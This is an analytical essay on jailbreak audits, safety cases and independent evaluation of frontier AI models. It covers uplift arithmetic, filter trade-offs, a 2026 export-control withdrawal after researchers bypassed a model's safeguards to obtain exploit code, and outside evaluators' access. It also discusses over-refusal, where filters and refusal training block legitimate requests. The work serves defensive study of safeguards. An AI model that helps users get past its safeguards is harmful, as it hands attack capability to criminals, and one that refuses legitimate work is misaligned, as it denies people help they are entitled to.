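Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards, so the case rests on capability tests and needs no robustness audit. The second kind is for a model with a dangerous capability, and the developer has to show that the safeguards hold. A red team attacks the assumptions behind that argument, with extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. The red team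 should be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that red-teaming measures how hard a capability is to reach, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one way to relate the two. A hypothetical developer pays a red team to play novice criminals and feeds the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much additional harm the AI system would cause.

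Here is a simplified version for the company, with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to write ransomware with its assistant. In a capability test, 12% of novices succeed with an unprotected copy of the assistant, compared with 2% using ordinary web search. Without safeguards, the assistant would add about 100 successful criminals a year. Testers playing the novices get usable help despite the safeguards 10% of the time, which reduces the 100 to 10. If account bans would stop half of those 10, five remain.

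Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working. Successful criminals would then appear at the unprotected rate of about eight a month. The total for the year depends on how fast the company repairs the damage:

| Published jailbreaks in a year | Time to repair each one | Added criminals in that year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 |
| One | One month | 13 |
| Two | One month | 21 |
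| Two | One week | 9 |

If the company's limit were 15, monthly repairs would keep it within the limit after one such jailbreak a year, but not after two. Halving the success rate in the audit would still leave a total of about 19 after two jailbreaks. Repairing each jailbreak within a week would lower the total to nine, so this company should spend any additional money on the repair team first.

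The argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* depends on several conditions that an auditor can check. The red team must be more competent than the average novice it represents, have at least as many resources, and be offered a large reward for success. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product, apart from account bans, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. The developer must also keep the safeguards in place and be able to bring the risk back down within a month if they suddenly fail.

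No robustness audit can check the figure of 1,000 people trying each year. If the true number is 3,000, every total in the table triples. The totals are still useful for comparing two versions or two safeguards, because the number of people who try is the same for both.

### Options between release and refusal

The company has failed its limit on expert hours. It also counts as failing its limit on harmful replies until the specialists read more responses. Instead of abandoning the release, it could fix the jailbreak and test again, add a filter, restrict who gets access, or watch for misuse and ban the people responsible.

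Developers often patch a model and retest it. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activations for signs of hacking, and improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated search had found. Patching has limits, though, since AISI's experts found new jailbreaks in every round.

Suppose the company's filter would catch 80% of the harmful replies and wrongly block 0.1% of harmless conversations. It would cut harmful replies from 14 a day to about three, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. That is roughly 900 blocked conversations for each harmful reply prevented, which might be acceptable for help with a weapon but not for a refund scam. Training a model to refuse more has a similar drawback. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding product much more reliably than Sonnet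 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets an answer. When a filter on Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Restricting access changes who can attack, so the company would have to revise its threat model. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Restrictions can also apply to individual users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The company deciding on release could reserve its assistant's hacking help for security staff whose identity it has checked, though a criminal might steal one of their accounts.

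Restrictions can start before release. After finding strong hacking ability in Astra, OpenAI scaled up robustness testing of its safeguards and paused internal work with the model where that work didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

Of these measures, only monitoring also lets the company test the forecast. The company assumed that one conversation in 10,000 would be an attack, and it can check that assumption only against records of real use.

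### The jailbreak report behind the June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, a test result led to the withdrawal of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. The order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

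According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the way Anthropic had responded to the problem. In both accounts, the test result played a part in the decision.

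Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its first statement, reported in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, it called the technique a potential jailbreak that was narrow and not universal. It later tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including one from a competitor, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration.

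If that is right, attackers gained almost nothing from this technique, however often it worked. The comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product while trying to get the ban lifted.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure measures resistance to this one known technique only. The government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. The repair took less than three weeks, within the one month that *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows.

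The dispute lasted partly because nobody had agreed on what counts as a serious jailbreak. A hacker had already claimed one shortly after the launch, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

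- capability gain, or how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- breadth, or how many different harmful tasks it works for
- ease of weaponization, which is high if it works on the first or second try and needs little skill
- discoverability, which is high if the technique is already online.

The company's nine-hour jailbreak would score high on breadth, because it works on most of the requests on the list. It would score low on discoverability until somebody publishes it. The audit hasn't measured capability gain, because nobody sent the same requests to a freely available model. If such a model gave equally good help with fraud, keeping the assistant off the market would prevent little fraud. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least protected model on the market would set the standard for all of them.

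### What system cards leave open

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes its standard safety test results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

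Franco's independent audit found that the success rate of two attack families had tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about critical jailbreaks, because a model can fail more often without failing catastrophically. But readers need a limit to judge whether 8.2% was acceptable, and the statement doesn't include one.

Readers of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card formed opposite impressions of its prompt injection results. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, highlighted that adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. Simula's researchers criticize the card for reporting such setbacks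 quietly under a reassuring headline, and they found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both readings can be right because they concern different models with different safeguards. A separate pass mark for each product and type of task would have shown which results were failures.

Developers can change even a written threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give significant help, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but if it does so when a model is close to the old threshold, outsiders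 can't tell whether the change reflects what it learned or just makes release easier. The developer could avoid this doubt about its motives by publishing the result under both wordings.

Developers can reasonably argue against relying on numbers alone. The Amazon finding might have counted as a failure under a simple limit on successful attacks, although Anthropic says it gave attackers nothing new. A published limit also tempts developers to train the model on the test. Anthropic's severity scale is meant to address the first problem, though Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect. It would still help to state in advance which score would stop a release.

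### What governments require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

Developers who sign the Code must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, with a safety margin, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. Their safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The Code sets no maximum attack success rate, so developers choose their own criterion and must justify it to the EU's AI Office, much as they would in a safety case.

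In the US, testing before release is based on a presidential order of June 2, 2026, and on agreements with individual companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to help with the tests, notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and let it test the fixes.

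A developer can decline a voluntary test, but the export controls showed that the government can still stop a model after release. Lawfare calls this a licensing system in practice. Without a published pass mark, a developer can't know beforehand which finding would lead to another order.

### Who checks the developer's verdict

In most of these cases the developer set the limit, ran the tests and wrote the report. The usual remedy is to bring in outsiders, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done since October 2026. In September, they signed an accord with the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

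Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff members have Anthropic equipment and desks. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations.

| Evaluator | Developer | Size or length | Subject |
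|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | The largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not stated | The model's internal workings during training |

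These projects show which rights an outside auditor can negotiate, although they mostly concern what the models do on their own and none is mainly an audit of jailbreaks.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions. The first major test of that arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed.

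Redactions had mostly not affected the important evidence in METR's earlier report on four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The difference has drawn political attention. On December 4, Byrne (2026), chair of a UK House of Commons committee, wrote a letter to Anthropic, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for the full report in confidence by December 11. Anthropic had declined to share it.

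OpenAI's terms are narrower. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

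Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, so the developer should be able to remove the method from the audit report. The developer has no comparable reason to remove the success rate, the hours spent finding the jailbreak, or the fact that a jailbreak still works.

Critics doubt that these arrangements provide real independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The criterion on shares rules out one conflict of interest but not the ones Gyges describes.

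Critics of OpenAI's safety programme focus on how much access outside assessors get. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised them access like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

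Lack of time is an older complaint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported in 2025 that METR had relatively little time to test two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally.

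That objection is strong for models that might act against their developer. It matters less for a jailbreak audit, where the right target is the finished product with its filters, but auditors still have too little time. Two experts working full time would need a week and a half to complete the 120 hours of failed attempts needed to meet the company's limit, and any success would restart the count. A few days' access is therefore too short to support a claim that experts need 40 hours to find a jailbreak, though it can reveal a weakness.

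Outside evaluators are also more useful when everyone knows what they are testing. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the claim the test was designed to check. A suitable claim for the company would be that outsiders who know how the filters work need at least 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. An evaluator could disprove this claim without access to the company's messages.

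### When to audit again

The pass applies only to the product the company tested. The company needs another full audit if it switches to a new model or adds a tool that lets the assistant act on its own. After a small change to the standing instructions or a filter, it can resend the saved attacks and run a short search for new ones. If either step finds more failures than expected, a full audit follows.

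The result can also become outdated even if the product doesn't change. If attacks rose from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the assistant would give 140 harmful replies a day with the same attack success rate, exceeding the limit of 25. The company should recalculate whenever it records a change in the number of attacks or the mix of requests.

Those records can also show that the measured rate no longer holds. At 14 harmful replies a day, the company should expect to count 98 a week if its monitoring catches them all. Chance alone would produce a count of 122 or more in only about one week in 100, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate. If monitoring catches only half, the expected count is 49 and the alarm level has to be lower.

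New attacks are another trigger, whether they come from a published paper, a much stronger attacker model or a member of the public. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A confirmed universal jailbreak should restart the expert search immediately, because it contradicts an assumption in the safety case.

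The company should also set a date in case none of this happens. The EU's Code requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which is the longest reasonable gap for an assistant used by millions. Testing can continue between dates. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse under an arrangement not tied to any one launch.
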